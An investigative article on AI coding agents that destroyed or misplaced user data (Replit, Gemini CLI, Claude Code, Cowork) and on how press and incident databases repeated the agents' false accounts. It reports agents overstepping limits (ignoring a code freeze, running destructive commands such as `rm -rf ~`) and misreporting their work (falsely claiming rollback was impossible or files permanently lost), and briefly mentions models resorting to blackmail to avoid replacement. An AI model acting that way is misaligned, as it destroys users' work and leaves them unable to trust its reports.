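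The separation protects live data whether the agent misreads a query, ignores a freeze or runs the wrong command for no identifiable reason. Replit could therefore fix the access without deciding whether the agent's explanation was true, and none of the changes addresses the "panic". Trying to make the agent calmer would have meant relying on the least verifiable sentence in the confession.

According to Replit's current documentation on production databases, the agent can't modify the production database, but changes to the database's structure reach it when the user publishes the app. Even with the separation, a harmful change like the push that Lemkin's agent reported could still affect live data, though now only after a person chooses to publish.

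The separation also meant that the one-click rollback that had recovered Lemkin's data no longer covered production databases. Replit now keeps a continuous history of each production database instead, going back seven days by default. Owners on some plans can extend this to 28 days, and any owner can turn it off.

Of Replit's changes, documentation access most directly addresses the agent's false claim about rollback. Masad said Replit would force the agent to search the company's documentation, and the 1 August release notes listed the ability to do so as a new feature. This treats the false claim as a gap in the agent's knowledge, but general documentation can't show whether a particular app has a usable restore point or whether its owner has switched the history off.

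The documentation can also be inconsistent. Replit's recovery guide lists the development database among the things a checkpoint rollback restores. But according to its guide to checkpoints, a rollback leaves the database alone unless the user selects "Database" as an additional option. An agent could quote either page accurately and still mislead the user. The confirmation dialog, which lists what the rollback will affect, is a better source than the agent's summary.

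Some of the rollback improvement that Replit announced was not new. Plushcap's *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding* summarizes a July blog post in which Replit presented the checkpoint and rollback system among a series of new features. In May, Soto had already described a system that restored both code and data, and Lemkin's recovery depended on it. Replit later added automatic recommendations for when to roll back code, according to its release notes, *August 8, 2025* (2025). These might have alerted Lemkin to the feature without his having to ask the agent, but the notes don't mention databases.

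The planning-only mode, Masad's answer to complaints about code freezes, took longer. Replit (2025) released it as Plan mode on 5 September. A user could switch it on to discuss the project "without modifying any code", in the words of Replit's *Plan vs. Build Mode*. It would have let Lemkin keep asking questions during his freeze. Before the release, SaaStr doubted that such a mode would enforce a freeze. The doubt seems right, since a user who returned to building would again depend on the agent following instructions.

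Replit has since moved away from that arrangement. Its current guide describes planning "without a separate mode" and advises users to say explicitly when they want a plan and no implementation. Like Lemkin's freeze, that is a written instruction to the agent. If the agent ignores it, the separate production database makes the result less dangerous than it was in July 2025, but the code has no comparable protection from an agent that starts building too soon.

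Replit announced the daily backups more than a year after the deletion, in *September 4, 2026* (2026). Each is a complete copy of the production database, independent of the continuous history, so it can be kept beyond a seven-day window if the owner's plan allows it. The owner has to turn them on. They would help a user who spent ten days believing an agent's false claim that rollback was impossible, but they don't make such a claim less likely.

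### The missing post-mortem, and Lemkin's return

Replit does not appear to have published the post-mortem that Masad promised. Plushcap's *July 2025 Summaries* (2025) counts seven posts on the company's blog that month. The closest to a post-mortem is a 589-word post on secure vibe coding, which mainly describes safety features. Replit may have completed an investigation and kept it private, or shared it only with Lemkin. Either way, the public has no company record of which command emptied the database, which checkpoint brought it back or who carried out the restore.

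Lemkin hardly stopped using Replit. On 21 July he tried a competing product, and the next day he explained why he was staying. He wrote that he was not loyal to the company and was "not even a fan at this point at all", but that the app still had advantages, starting with the fact that he already knew it. He had lost some trust in it, and that day he advised anyone using AI agents to understand completely what data they can touch, "because they will touch it".

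## Gemini CLI, July 2025: the lost files and the disputed explanation

Gemini CLI also wrongly reported a permanent data loss. AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* dates the episode to 21 July 2025. The agent moved some of Anuraag Gupta's experimental files, couldn't find them again and told him that it had lost his data for good. Several outlets reported that it had destroyed the files, but Gupta later found them at the top level of his C: drive. By then he had published a detailed but mistaken explanation of how the agent had overwritten them one after another. Two AI models had helped him with the analysis.

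Outsiders have better evidence about this session than about Lemkin's. Gupta wrote a blog post and attached a record of the conversation to a bug report he filed with the Gemini CLI project (GitHub issue 4586). In the Hacker News thread copied by frontpage, readers quoted his prompt, several of the commands and the agent's confession, and some checked his explanation against the command output.

### The session, command by command

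Gupta had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and wanted to compare it with Gemini CLI. He started Gemini in a test folder called `claude-code-experiments`. He asked it to rename that folder to "AI CLI experiments" and move all the existing files in it to "anuraag_xyz project".

The first part failed because Gemini couldn't rename the folder it was running in. It wrote "Let's try a different approach" and decided to create the new folder first and then move the files. A Hacker News reader called nojs is wary of this phrase from coding agents, since it often appears when a task has turned out to be impossible and the agent should stop and tell the user. Here the second part of the request was still possible, so carrying on was defensible. But Gupta's wording left it unclear where the new folder should go. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic”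 Failure* (2025) takes him to have wanted it inside the old one. Gemini tried to put it one level up:

`mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"`

The command `mkdir` creates a folder. The two dots stand for the parent of the current folder, here the desktop, and the quotation marks hold together a name that contains a space. No error appeared, and `mkdir` prints nothing on Windows when it succeeds, so nothing yet indicated a problem.

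Next came the move:

`move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`

The asterisk matches every file in the current folder but none of the subfolders. Gemini treated the move as successful, reread the original folder and found only subfolders, which it then tried to move separately. It did check the disk after the move, but it looked only at the original folder, which could show that the files were gone but not where they had ended up.

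Gupta couldn't find the new folder on his desktop. He asked Gemini to undo what it had done, according to WinBuzzer, but the attempts to retrieve the files failed. Mashable's *Google Gemini deletes user’s code* (2025) reports that the confession followed several unsuccessful searches.

### What Gemini could see and what it inferred

Gemini began its confession with "I have failed you completely and catastrophically" and ended it by calling the episode an "unacceptable, irreversible failure". The statements in between vary widely in quality.

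Gemini wrote that the project folder was now empty, which it could observe directly. Its statement that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently" was a guess, as the word "likely" indicated. It also wrote that it had "misinterpreted" its move commands as successful and that they had sent the files to "an unknown location". It was right about the location but went too far in saying it had misinterpreted the commands. The reading it withdrew was about half right, because the commands had moved the files, though not to the desktop.

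Gemini's statement "I have lost your data" does not follow from any of this. Files moved to an unknown location still exist unless there is reason to think otherwise, and the natural next step is to search for them. Gemini said the security limits of its environment kept it from searching outside the project folder. As the Replit agent had done with rollback, Gemini presented a limit on what it could see as a fact about what the user could recover.

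The limit was also narrower than Gemini suggested. According to Google's documentation, the agent's tools for listing, reading and searching files work only inside a root directory, usually the folder where the user launched the program. But the shell tool had just moved files out of that directory, so a shell command such as `dir C:\`, which lists the top level of the drive, would probably have worked too. The reader clippyplz also noticed that Gemini insisted throughout the session that it could see only the project folder, yet seemed quite willing to act outside it.

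Gemini had all the information it needed to write a more useful message, which would have told Gupta that the files were no longer in the folder, that their location was unknown, and that he should search the whole drive for one of the file names.

### The overwriting explanation

Gupta's post gave a more specific account of the loss. He introduced it by admitting to "almost zero knowledge" of how the Windows command line works. He also said AI had helped him analyze the events and write the passage, and he asked experts whether it was accurate.

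The explanation has three steps. First, `mkdir` failed and Gemini didn't detect the failure. Second, when the destination of a `move` does not exist, Windows renames the file to the destination's name instead of moving it. Third, `move *` handled the files one at a time, so each took the name `anuraag_xyz project` and replaced the one before it, until only the last was left.

Gemini had already said in its confession that `mkdir` had likely failed. The analysis treated the failure as settled, so it had to explain how moves that appeared to succeed could have destroyed the files. The renaming rule seemed to explain this.

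That rule does hold for a single file. konomi.app's *Move to a Different Directory* describes a move to a path that doesn't exist as a move combined with a rename. Gupta's post attributed the rule to Microsoft's official documentation, but two readers, magicalist and gerdesj, couldn't find it there. Microsoft's page on `move` covers moving files between folders and renaming folders, but not moving files to a missing destination. One detail on the page also counts against the explanation. By default, `move` asks for confirmation before it overwrites a file, unless the command runs from a batch script (a file of commands that Windows runs in sequence).

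The explanation fails at the step from one file to many, because neither of the behaviors readers described would destroy any files. According to the reader layer8, Windows rejects a wildcard move to a missing destination with the message "Cannot move multiple files to a single file". Ukv expected the same message, and konomi.app also warns that such a move causes an error. But another reader, llm_nerd, maintained that Windows creates the missing folder and moves everything into it.

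Gupta's explanation could still be right if Gemini CLI had turned the asterisk into a separate command for each file, as HocusLocus suggested an agent might, and if something had also turned off the confirmation prompt. layer8 thought the agent might be running its commands from a batch file, which would have turned off the prompt. There is little evidence for either. The quoted session contains one `move` with an asterisk, and according to Google's earlier documentation, Gemini CLI ran Windows commands with `cmd.exe /c`, which passes a single command to the older Windows command program.

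AI Incident Database quotes a description of the attached record as the "full powershell conversation", which may cause confusion about which program ran the commands. PowerShell is a newer command program than `cmd.exe` and has its own rules. Gupta may have launched Gemini from PowerShell while Gemini ran its commands in `cmd.exe`. The distinction makes little difference to the explanation. Microsoft's *Move-Item* describes a similar case in PowerShell, in which the first item takes the missing folder's name and the command then reports that the file already exists, so the later files don't replace it.

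### Three files and five predictions

Suppose the folder held only three files, a, b and c. The table shows where they would be under each explanation after the `mkdir` and the wildcard move. The last row gives the outcome that Gupta and the readers of his post reported.

| Explanation | Original folder | Desktop | Elsewhere | Error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `mkdir` failed and each file overwrote the last | Empty | One file named `anuraag_xyz project`, with the contents of c | Nothing | No |
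| `mkdir` failed and `cmd.exe` refused the move | a, b, c | Nothing | Nothing | Yes |
| `mkdir` failed and PowerShell ran the move | b, c | One file named `anuraag_xyz project`, with the contents of a | Nothing | Yes |
| `mkdir` created the folder on the desktop | Empty | A folder containing a, b, c | Nothing | No |
| `mkdir` created the folder in another place | Empty | Nothing | a, b, c | No |
| Reported outcome | No files left | Nothing found | Files in `C:\` | None mentioned |

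Only the fifth explanation fits. The first was doubtful even before Gupta found his files, because no surviving file had turned up. If each file had overwritten the last, one should have remained, under an odd name with no extension. clippyplz found no sign of it in the command output, and Ukv also pointed out that it should be on the desktop. Gupta's post placed the renamed file in the original folder, which the reader crazygringo thought was a mistake, since ".." refers to the parent folder. The original folder doesn't fit either, because Gemini reported it empty.

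The subfolders also complicate the explanation. A file called `anuraag_xyz project` on the desktop would have blocked Gemini from moving folders to that name. If there was no such file, `move` could have renamed the first folder to `anuraag_xyz project`. Either way, as clippyplz argued, something should have been left on the desktop.

Ukv guessed that `mkdir` had worked but that its path led somewhere unexpected. Another reader, daxfohl, first suspected that Gemini CLI had deleted the files when it found that their destination was outside the project. daxfohl later decided this was unlikely, wrote that the files had to be somewhere, "maybe root folder", and advised Gupta to keep looking.

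That turned out to be correct. Gupta wrote in a comment on issue 4586, "I did find these files in the C:\ root upon a deeper search." suttontom quoted the comment at the end of the Hacker News thread on frontpage. Gupta apologized for raising the alarm and thanked a user called amensel for flagging the problem. He blamed Gemini's responses and the later "analysis" by Gemini and Claude, which he said "really sent me down a bad rabbit hole".

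suttontom called Gupta technically incompetent and the post a "false story". The story was indeed false, but the criticism is harsher than Gupta deserves. He had published the commands that let others find the mistake, disclosed that AI had helped with the analysis, asked for corrections and then corrected himself.

### Why the files were in C:\

Neither Gupta's comment nor the discussion explains how files meant for the desktop reached the top of the drive. One conjecture about the quotation marks accounts for most of the evidence.

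When one Windows program starts another, it hands over the command as a line of text. If that text contains quotation marks, the first program often puts a backslash in front of each to protect it. Gemini's command would then have reached `cmd.exe` as:

`mkdir \"..\anuraag_xyz project\"`

`cmd.exe` doesn't treat the backslash as an escape character. At the start of a path, a backslash means the top level of the current drive. The path therefore starts at `C:\`, goes up one level, which has no effect at the top of a drive, and then enters `anuraag_xyz project`. `mkdir` creates `C:\anuraag_xyz project`, prints nothing and exits normally. The `move` command has the same quotation marks around its destination, so it sends the files to the same wrong place. Its asterisk has no quotation marks and still matches the contents of Gupta's folder.

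This would explain the silent `mkdir`, the successful moves, the empty source folder and the location of the files. The obvious alternative, a wrong working directory, explains less. If Gemini CLI had run the command from another folder, the asterisk would have matched the files in that folder, and Gupta's would not have moved.

One weakness of the conjecture is that Gemini's attempts to retrieve the files failed, although a command garbled in the same way might have led it back to the right folder. The way Gemini wrote those commands could explain the failure. A path ending in an asterisk, for instance, would pick up a stray backslash after the asterisk and probably fail. The conjecture also implies that Gupta's files were inside a folder called `anuraag_xyz project` on the C: drive, not loose at the top level, and his phrase "in the C:\ root" could mean either. Running one quoted `mkdir`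 in the July 2025 version of Gemini CLI on Windows would be a quick test.

Gupta's quoted comment also does not make clear whether he recovered every file and subfolder, or how long the search took. It does not establish whether `mkdir` reported success normally or whether Gemini CLI lost an error message before the model could read it.

### How the two accounts affected the search

Gupta reasonably began by checking the desktop, where the folder should have been, and asking the agent that had moved the files to put them back. After the agent said in its confession that recovery was impossible, he seems to have stopped looking until amensel questioned the story.

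The AI-assisted analysis was probably a greater obstacle to finding the files than the confession. Gemini had at least written that the files were in an unknown location, which left open the possibility of finding them. According to the analysis, each file had replaced the one before, so there was nothing left to find and no reason to search the drive. The analysis also looked more trustworthy than the confession because it named commands and referred to Microsoft.

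Searching a drive for a remembered file name takes a few minutes and changes nothing on the disk, so it carries none of the risk of a mistaken database rollback. It would have been worth trying even with a very small chance of success. In Gupta's defense, he had little at stake. The code was purely experimental, according to Mashable, and he had set up the folder for such tests.

Gupta also concluded that he should change tools, writing in his post that he was ready to pay for a Claude subscription and "happy to pay for an AI that doesn't accidentally delete my files". On Hacker News, lordgrenville asked why he was confident that Claude wouldn't do the same, and other readers gave examples. dkersten had watched Claude delete every file in a database code folder while redoing a task already marked as complete. gpm had asked it to remove one function and seen it delete the whole file. These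 anecdotes don't show how often either product deletes files. But they describe real deletions, whereas Gemini had only misplaced Gupta's files, so the episode was a poor reason to think Claude safer.

Gupta had other reasons for not using Gemini CLI, though. He told Mashable by email that he used the Gemini 2.5 Pro model for everyday tasks but had found Gemini CLI "quite bad, slow and unreliable", and that he would continue with Claude Code for now. Finding the files doesn't affect his complaint about speed. He also maintained in his correction that the bug was still valid from a user's point of view, though "not nearly as severe". That seems fair, since Gemini had put his files somewhere he hadn't asked for and then told him they were gone.

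He advised other users to restrict such tools to a specific folder, give them a clear instruction file with milestones, and push code to GitHub at each milestone. Pushing to GitHub is the most dependable of these steps, since a copy on another computer survives whatever the local agent does. The folder restriction would also have helped if it had applied to shell commands. The files had left the project folder, so a block on writing outside it would have stopped the move and kept them where they were. daxfohl doubted this at first, assuming the files had been deleted inside the folder. The restriction would also have blocked part of what Gupta wanted, because renaming the project folder meant acting outside it, as another reader, pmxi, observed.

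### Checking the destination

Gupta proposed a read-after-write check. In his post, he faulted Gemini for never confirming that `mkdir` had worked before moving any files, which WinBuzzer treats as the core failure. The proposal doesn't depend on the overwriting explanation, and most of it still holds after the correction.

Programmers needed to check that one step had worked before taking the next long before coding agents existed. A commenter on Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files* recalled a classic mistake in human-written scripts, where the script tries to enter a folder that doesn't exist, ignores the error and then deletes everything in its current folder. In Gupta's session, Gemini CLI could have guarded against a similar mistake by listing the new folder after creating it, moving one file, listing the folder again, and moving the rest only if that file had arrived.

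A check of this kind might have missed the fault, depending on how Gemini carried it out. If `mkdir` had failed, any attempt to list the folder would have revealed the failure. If the quotation marks were to blame, `dir "..\anuraag_xyz project"` might have gone to the wrong folder in the same way as the commands it was meant to check. It would then have listed the files in `C:\anuraag_xyz project` and appeared to confirm that they were in the right place. To detect the error, the agent would have needed to compare the full path that `dir` prints above its listing with the intended one, not just count the files.

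A check through a separate tool would be more independent, but Gemini's file-listing tool worked only inside the project folder. The shell tool could write to places that the file tools couldn't read. Asking the model to be more careful wouldn't fix this flaw in the harness. Either the shell should be unable to write outside the project, or the agent should be able to read wherever it has written.

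A simpler safeguard against the renaming problem that Gupta described is to end the destination with a backslash, which makes `move` treat the name as a folder. When the reader fireattack tried this with a missing folder, Windows displayed the error "The system cannot find the path specified" and moved nothing. But as fireattack added, nobody can be sure that a model will write the backslash, and it would not have helped if `mkdir` had created the folder in the wrong place.

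### Google's response

Google did not answer Mashable's request for comment before publication, and it doesn't appear to have replied publicly to Gupta since. The quoted correction doesn't identify amensel as a Google employee.

OECD's *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025) states that Google issued "urgent patches", but these most likely addressed separate security flaws rather than the file loss. The source is an AI-generated summary that combines the file loss with those flaws, which could let an attacker run unauthorized code and steal data.

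Google has since switched Gemini CLI from `cmd.exe` to PowerShell for running commands on Windows, according to the tool's 2026 documentation. This would change how Windows handles the quotation marks in a command like Gupta's. The documentation includes no reason for the switch.

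## How the press and incident databases used the agents' accounts

Most reporters who covered the Replit deletion worked from Lemkin's posts and screenshots and the statement Masad posted on 20 July. Some also did their own reporting. Nolan (2025) obtained comments from Lemkin for Fortune's *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, and TechTarget quoted several industry analysts. Athrappully (2025) writes in *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* that The Epoch Times asked Replit for comment and had received no reply by publication.

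Other outlets relied on earlier coverage. SFist cites SFGate, PCMag, Tom's Hardware and Gizmodo, and credits PCMag for screenshots in which the agent calls its actions a "catastrophic failure of judgment". Elsewhere the agent's words are "a catastrophic error in judgment" and "a catastrophic failure on my part", so someone probably blended the two. The mistake is harmless, but it shows how far some reports were from the original conversation. None of the reports compared here cites a command log or a database record. Several repeat the agent's statement that it panicked, but their agreement doesn't make the statement more likely to be true.

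### Ten reports compared

Reporters treated the Replit agent's account very differently. BGR's *AI 'Vibe Coding' Agent Deleted An Entire Database Because It Panicked* put the agent's explanation in its headline. Landymore's *AI-Powered Coding Assistant Deletes Company Database, Says Restoring It Is Impossible* led with the agent's false claim that the database could not be restored, then explained that the rollback had worked. Analytics India Magazine's *Replit AI Deletes the Company's Entire Database and Lies About it* accused the agent of lying but accepted its claim that a rollback was impossible. CPO Magazine's *Replit AI Meltdown Trashes Vibe Coding Project* barely used the agent's confession but also described the loss as permanent.

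The table compares these reports with six others. The last column covers causes that came from neither the agent nor Lemkin. "Fix only" means the report mentions Replit's plan to separate its databases without presenting the shared database as a cause.

| Report | Agent's words in the headline | "Panicked" | Recovery | Cause from another source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nolan (Fortune) | Yes, quoted | Attributed ("admitted") | Reported | Fix only |
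| Tom's Hardware | Yes, quoted | Attributed | Not reported | Fix only |
| SFist | Mentions panic | Attributed in the text | Reported | Fix only |
| The Stack | No | Attributed ("claiming") | Not reported, but cites the rollback documentation | Fix only |
| Analytics India Magazine | No | Attributed ("admitted") | Called impossible | Fix only |
| heise online | No | Attributed | Says a backup existed and could be imported | Yes, the shared database |
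| Gil (Gizmodo) | No | Attributed, then treated as the cause | Reported | No |
| BGR | Yes, as fact | Fact in the headline, attributed in the text | Not reported | No |
| Landymore (Futurism) | Yes, paraphrased | Attributed | Reported | No |
| CPO Magazine | No | Not mentioned | Called impossible | Yes, the lack of separate databases |

CPO Magazine avoided the agent's version of the cause but still got the damage wrong. Its explanation, one of the two best in the table, came from Richard Bird, a security executive who criticized Replit's design without relying on what the agent said. Its account of the outcome is one of the two worst in the table.

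### How "panicked" became an explanation

Nearly every outlet that said the agent panicked attributed the word to the agent, though BGR's headline is an exception. But the attribution often covered only part of the claim. Gil writes that the agent "admitted to having 'panicked'", and continues, "This led Replit to run an unauthorized command that deleted the database." The second sentence presents the panic as the cause of the deletion without attributing that explanation to the agent.

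"Admitted" has a similar effect. People can only admit things that are true and that they know, so the verb implies that the agent's statement was both. Fortune, Tom's Hardware, Gizmodo, SFist and Analytics India Magazine all used some form of it for the confession. It fits the breach of the freeze, which Lemkin's instructions and Masad's statement support, but not the panic, for which the only evidence is the agent's word. The Stack was more accurate in writing that the model was "claiming" it had panicked.

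By 20 July, Masad had given a more useful explanation. He wrote that the "agent in development deleted data from the production database", which identifies the agent's access as the problem. heise online was more explicit, reporting that development and production shared a database. Most of the other reports mention the plan to separate the two only as part of Replit's response. Their readers learn that the agent panicked and that Replit is changing something, but not how the two are connected.

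Some readers who commented on the Tom's Hardware report handled the story better than the report did. scottsoapbox asked why the AI had access to production databases. -Fran- asked how an AI could panic at all, and whether people should just call such things bugs. edzieba answered that an AI can't panic, and that a model asked for its reasoning draws on the many excuses for failure in its training text and produces something common enough to be plausible.

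That explains "I panicked" well, but it is too sweeping for the rest of the confession, which may contain accurate details. jp7189 saw another problem, joking that AI would make a handy scapegoat for developers. Coverage focused on a remorseful agent does leave less room to ask why a company gave it that access or why a customer relied on it.

The human vocabulary also encouraged comparisons with a different kind of failure. BGR follows the confession with a reference to "recent reports of AI lashing out when threatened". TechTarget mentions a June 2025 Anthropic report in which models resorted to blackmail and leaked information when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. Lemkin's published posts contain no sign of such a motive, and too much access and a misreading of the database are enough to explain the deletion.

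### How recovered data stayed lost in print

Lemkin posted on 18 July that the rollback had worked. LatestLY reproduced that post on 22 July, next to his account of the agent telling him it couldn't work. Reporters who read his whole thread would have seen the correction, but some seem to have read only the post announcing the deletion, which had almost 2.5 million views by Athrappully's count.

Athrappully wrote on 23 July that Lemkin had "no ability to roll back the changes" and would never trust Replit again. A few paragraphs later, the article quotes Masad saying that Replit had backups and a one-click restore, but it doesn't mention the contradiction. Maruccia's TechSpot article, *Vibe coding dream turns to nightmare as Replit deletes developer's database*, came closer to resolving it. Maruccia wrote that Replit "allegedly" offered no built-in way to roll back, and that Lemkin eventually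 recovered an earlier version. NDTV mentioned the backups but not the recovery.

The clearest example of the error is in Analytics India Magazine, which reported that "there was no way to reverse the operation", citing Lemkin's early post and what it called the AI's "own logs". That material came from the chat, so the magazine was presenting the agent's mistaken opinion as a record.

The article also quotes Masad's statement, so it must have appeared at least two days after Lemkin announced the recovery. It lists the one-click restore among the "improvements" Masad cited, although Masad had written "we have backups", in the present tense. Treating the restore as a planned feature removes the conflict with the agent's claim, since a function Replit had yet to build couldn't have helped Lemkin. Tom's Hardware made a milder version of this mistake, writing that backups and rollbacks were "also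 going to be improved" without mentioning that a rollback had already worked.

Analytics India Magazine later used AI to draft a list of takeaways from the article and added it to the page. One takeaway is that Replit deleted the database "without warning or a rollback option". Replit's agent first made the false claim about rollback, Lemkin posted it, a journalist repeated it in the article, and another AI system then repeated it in the takeaways. In December 2026 the page still carried both the article's claim and the takeaway.

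### The case for quoting the agent

Reporters had good reasons to quote the agent anyway. Its messages were part of the event, and its false claim about rollback misled Lemkin, so a report without that claim would leave out one of the main things that went wrong. Lemkin had also published the messages himself, which gave reporters a reasonable basis for attributing them to the agent.

Exact quotation can also help readers test an account. For example, heise online named the command `npm run db:push` and attributed it to Lemkin's screenshots. A programmer can look up what such a command normally does and notice that the confession doesn't quite match, which a paraphrase such as "the agent wiped the database" would not have allowed.

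This defense covers quoting an agent, but not repeating its claims as fact. Landymore's headline is accurate as a report of what the agent wrote, but someone who reads only the headline will probably conclude that the database was gone. Adding the word "falsely" would have prevented this, as in TechTarget's statement that the agent "falsely claimed" the database couldn't be rolled back.

Quoting an agent also works better when readers can see the question it was answering. Tom's Hardware printed Lemkin's leading question about the freeze and explained that somebody had prompted the agent to score its own behavior. Nolan wrote only that the agent made its admissions "when questioned", which is true but doesn't show how much of the answer came from the question.

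The same distinction applies to the Gemini coverage. Outlets could defensibly quote the agent's confession, since it existed, but two of them used it as evidence of what had happened on the disk. dev.ua's *I have completely and catastrophically failed you* takes most of its headline from the confession and credits Gemini with having "at least admitted its mistake", although the loss Gemini admitted to hadn't happened. LatestLY went further and reported as fact that Gemini gave up because "the files were deleted permanently".

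### What entered the incident databases

Incident databases collect press reports of such incidents so that researchers, companies and regulators can find them later. Wang and colleagues point out that the databases label these reports without checking them, so a press error can remain in a database after news coverage ends.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* covers the Replit deletion and draws on five news reports. Its description includes the most important correction, that the agent "incorrectly claimed rollback was impossible, delaying recovery". But its title refers to "Loss of Production Data", and the description reports "significant data loss" without stating that Lemkin got the data back. The entry also lists "end users of the SaaStr database" among those allegedly harmed, although Lemkin's app was a demo that never shipped.

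The entry's automated classification puts the case under "Lack of capability or robustness" and marks the harm as unintentional, even though the agent had told Lemkin that it lied on purpose. The classification seems to fit the evidence better than the agent's account does.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, on Gemini CLI, rests on a single article by WinBuzzer, and its errors are easier to trace. The entry presents as a finding what began as Gemini's guess that `mkdir` had failed. Gupta trusted that guess and based his overwriting theory on it, but warned readers that he lacked expertise. WinBuzzer called the theory a "technical analysis", left out the warning, and stated that "the folder was never created" and that Gemini had permanently deleted everything except the last file. Relying on WinBuzzer, the database entry summarized Gupta as reporting a failed command and moves that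 "overwrote all but one file".

WinBuzzer dropped Gupta's caveat, but it can't be blamed for missing his correction, since it probably published before he found his files. The database's editors linked to Gupta's bug report, where he later announced that the files were in `C:\`, so a careful reader could find the correction from the entry. But the entry's summary still described the files as permanently deleted, and ended with Gemini acknowledging an "unacceptable, irreversible failure".

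The two entries also refer to each other as similar incidents. WinBuzzer had likewise described a "pattern of AI-driven data loss", while noting that Lemkin's data "was eventually recovered". The incidents are similar, though more because each agent wrongly told its user the loss was final than because data was lost.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that automatically collects incidents from the news. It labels its summaries as AI-generated and warns that they don't represent the OECD's official views. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* gives "permanent data loss" as part of its reason for classifying the case as an incident. It mentions neither the rollback nor the agent's false claim about it. The case would probably still qualify without the word "permanent", because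 the agent deleted live data and Lemkin lost working time. But the entry will mislead anyone who uses it to judge how severe such failures are.

The OECD monitor's Gemini entry mixes Gupta's lost files with separate security flaws. Its summary attributes "silent data exfiltration and accidental deletion of user files" to one set of flaws, "improper command validation and hallucinated shell commands". Gupta's session involved no exfiltration, or data theft, and the explanation under the summary discusses only the deleted files. The entry also lists harm to "human or fundamental rights", a label that fits stolen data far better than a misplaced folder of experiments, so the mixing may have affected the classification as well as the wording. "Hallucinated" is also doubtful for Gupta's case, because Gemini's move commands were real and did move the files.

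### From the databases into research

Several papers from 2026 took the Replit case from these records or from the press. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) describes a newer catalog that separates harm to a real party from a demonstration that harm is possible. It uses Replit as its example of "real data loss", in contrast to an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers had only demonstrated. That classification is correct, but the example omits that the loss was temporary, which matters when comparing it with cases where nobody recovered the data.

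Other papers added details that their sources don't support. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* includes a `DROP DATABASE` command in its reconstruction and cites an OECD record from 19 July 2025 as the public source, but OECD's summary of the incident doesn't mention a command. The paper labels its version a reconstruction but formats it like a log, with a prompt, a tool call and a change to the database. A later user who copies the tool call without that label could easily mistake it for evidence.

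*From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* advises investigators to rely on logs, database state and platform records "rather than the agent's narrative". That is sound advice, but public reporting needs checking too, since it was the source of the paper's doubtful link between the invented people and the deletion.

*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) correctly reports in one sentence that the agent said a rollback was impossible and that the platform's rollback then restored the data. It cites posts by Lemkin and Masad directly, which was probably safer, more than a year later, than relying on an incident database entry.

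### How much the agents' words influenced the record

An agent's influence on a report is documented if the report cites the agent's message for a claim, repeats its distinctive wording, or can be traced back to it through public intermediate steps. If a report only agrees with the agent, the influence is likely at most. The table applies this standard to the false or doubtful details that lasted longest.

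| Detail | Apparent origin | Where it reappeared | Agent's influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rollback was possible | Replit's agent, then Lemkin's early post | Analytics India Magazine, Athrappully | Documented |
| "Months of work" | Replit's agent | Headline in 80 Level | Documented |
| The loss was permanent | Not stated | CPO Magazine, OECD | Likely |
| Gupta's files overwrote one another | Gemini's guess, then Gupta's AI-assisted analysis | WinBuzzer, AI Incident Database | Documented, but indirect |
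| The agent deleted a "codebase" | Unclear | Gil, NDTV | Doubtful |
| Invented people served to hide the deletion | Reports that ran separate complaints together | SFist, OECD | None apparent |

The "codebase" error may have come more from Masad's statement than from the agent. The statement promised a planning mode that would let users work "without risking your codebase", and NDTV paraphrased that line in the same article that reported the loss of an "entire code base". CPO Magazine itself exaggerated the loss as "weeks of work", although by its own dates Lemkin had started on 12 July, less than a week before the deletion.

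The confession may have made the story bigger, but that is harder to establish. A line like "I destroyed months of your work in seconds" appeals to editors, and Fortune and Tom's Hardware both put the agent's self-accusation in their headlines. However, the deletion of a well-known investor's database would have drawn some attention anyway, and Lemkin's anger was also very quotable.

His wording may have influenced the headlines more than the agent's did. He had written that Replit went "rogue" and "lied". All five headlines in the AI Incident Database's Replit entry accuse the agent of going rogue, lying or telling "fibs", and only one, from Tom's Hardware, quotes the agent.

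## Later deletions and what those agents said, October 2025 to November 2026

Coding agents kept deleting data after July 2025, and several of the people affected published what the agent wrote afterward. Some of these messages made headlines, as the Replit confession had. Most of the users looked for their data elsewhere instead of relying on the agent to tell them whether it could be recovered.

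### Deleted home directories, October to December 2025

In December 2025, a Reddit user called LovesWorkin asked Claude Code to clean up packages in an old project. Docker's *AI Coding Agent Horror Stories* gives the command that the agent ran:

`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

The command `rm -rf` deletes folders and their contents without asking for confirmation. The first three names are project folders, but `~` stands for the user's home directory, which on this Mac held documents, photos, application settings and saved passwords. The tilde caused the loss. Docker mistakenly blames the trailing slash, but `rm -rf ~` deletes the same directory without it. Docker acknowledges that nobody knows exactly why the agent added the tilde.

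There was probably no confession in this case, because the command also deleted the credentials that Claude Code needed to contact Anthropic's servers. The cause of the loss is still clearer than in Lemkin's case, because the command is public and anyone who knows the shell can see what it would do.

Docker reports that the files couldn't be recovered because the Mac's drive had already cleared the freed space. It doesn't say whether the user had a copy elsewhere. Docker sells software that isolates agents from the rest of a computer, so it has a commercial interest in such stories.

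Two earlier reports to the Claude Code project describe similar losses. On 21 October, Mike Wolak reported that the agent had run `rm -rf` from the top of the file system on a Linux installation. The log contained thousands of "Permission denied" messages for system folders the agent couldn't delete, but Wolak's own files were gone. Wolak had left the permission prompts on, and Anthropic labeled the report as a bug and a security matter. The other report, from 28 November, said the agent had accidentally created a folder named `~` and later tried to remove it with `rm -rf ~`. The shell replaced the tilde with the path of the real home directory. An agent in this case could truthfully write that it had meant to remove a stray folder and still be wrong about what it had removed.

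Docker also reports that in early 2026, the investor Nick Davidov let Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office tasks, delete temporary Office files from his wife's desktop. Cowork deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos, at least 15,000 files, using commands that bypass the Mac's Trash. Davidov recovered the photos from iCloud, which keeps deleted files for 30 days.

### DataTalks.Club, February 2026: a snapshot the user could not see

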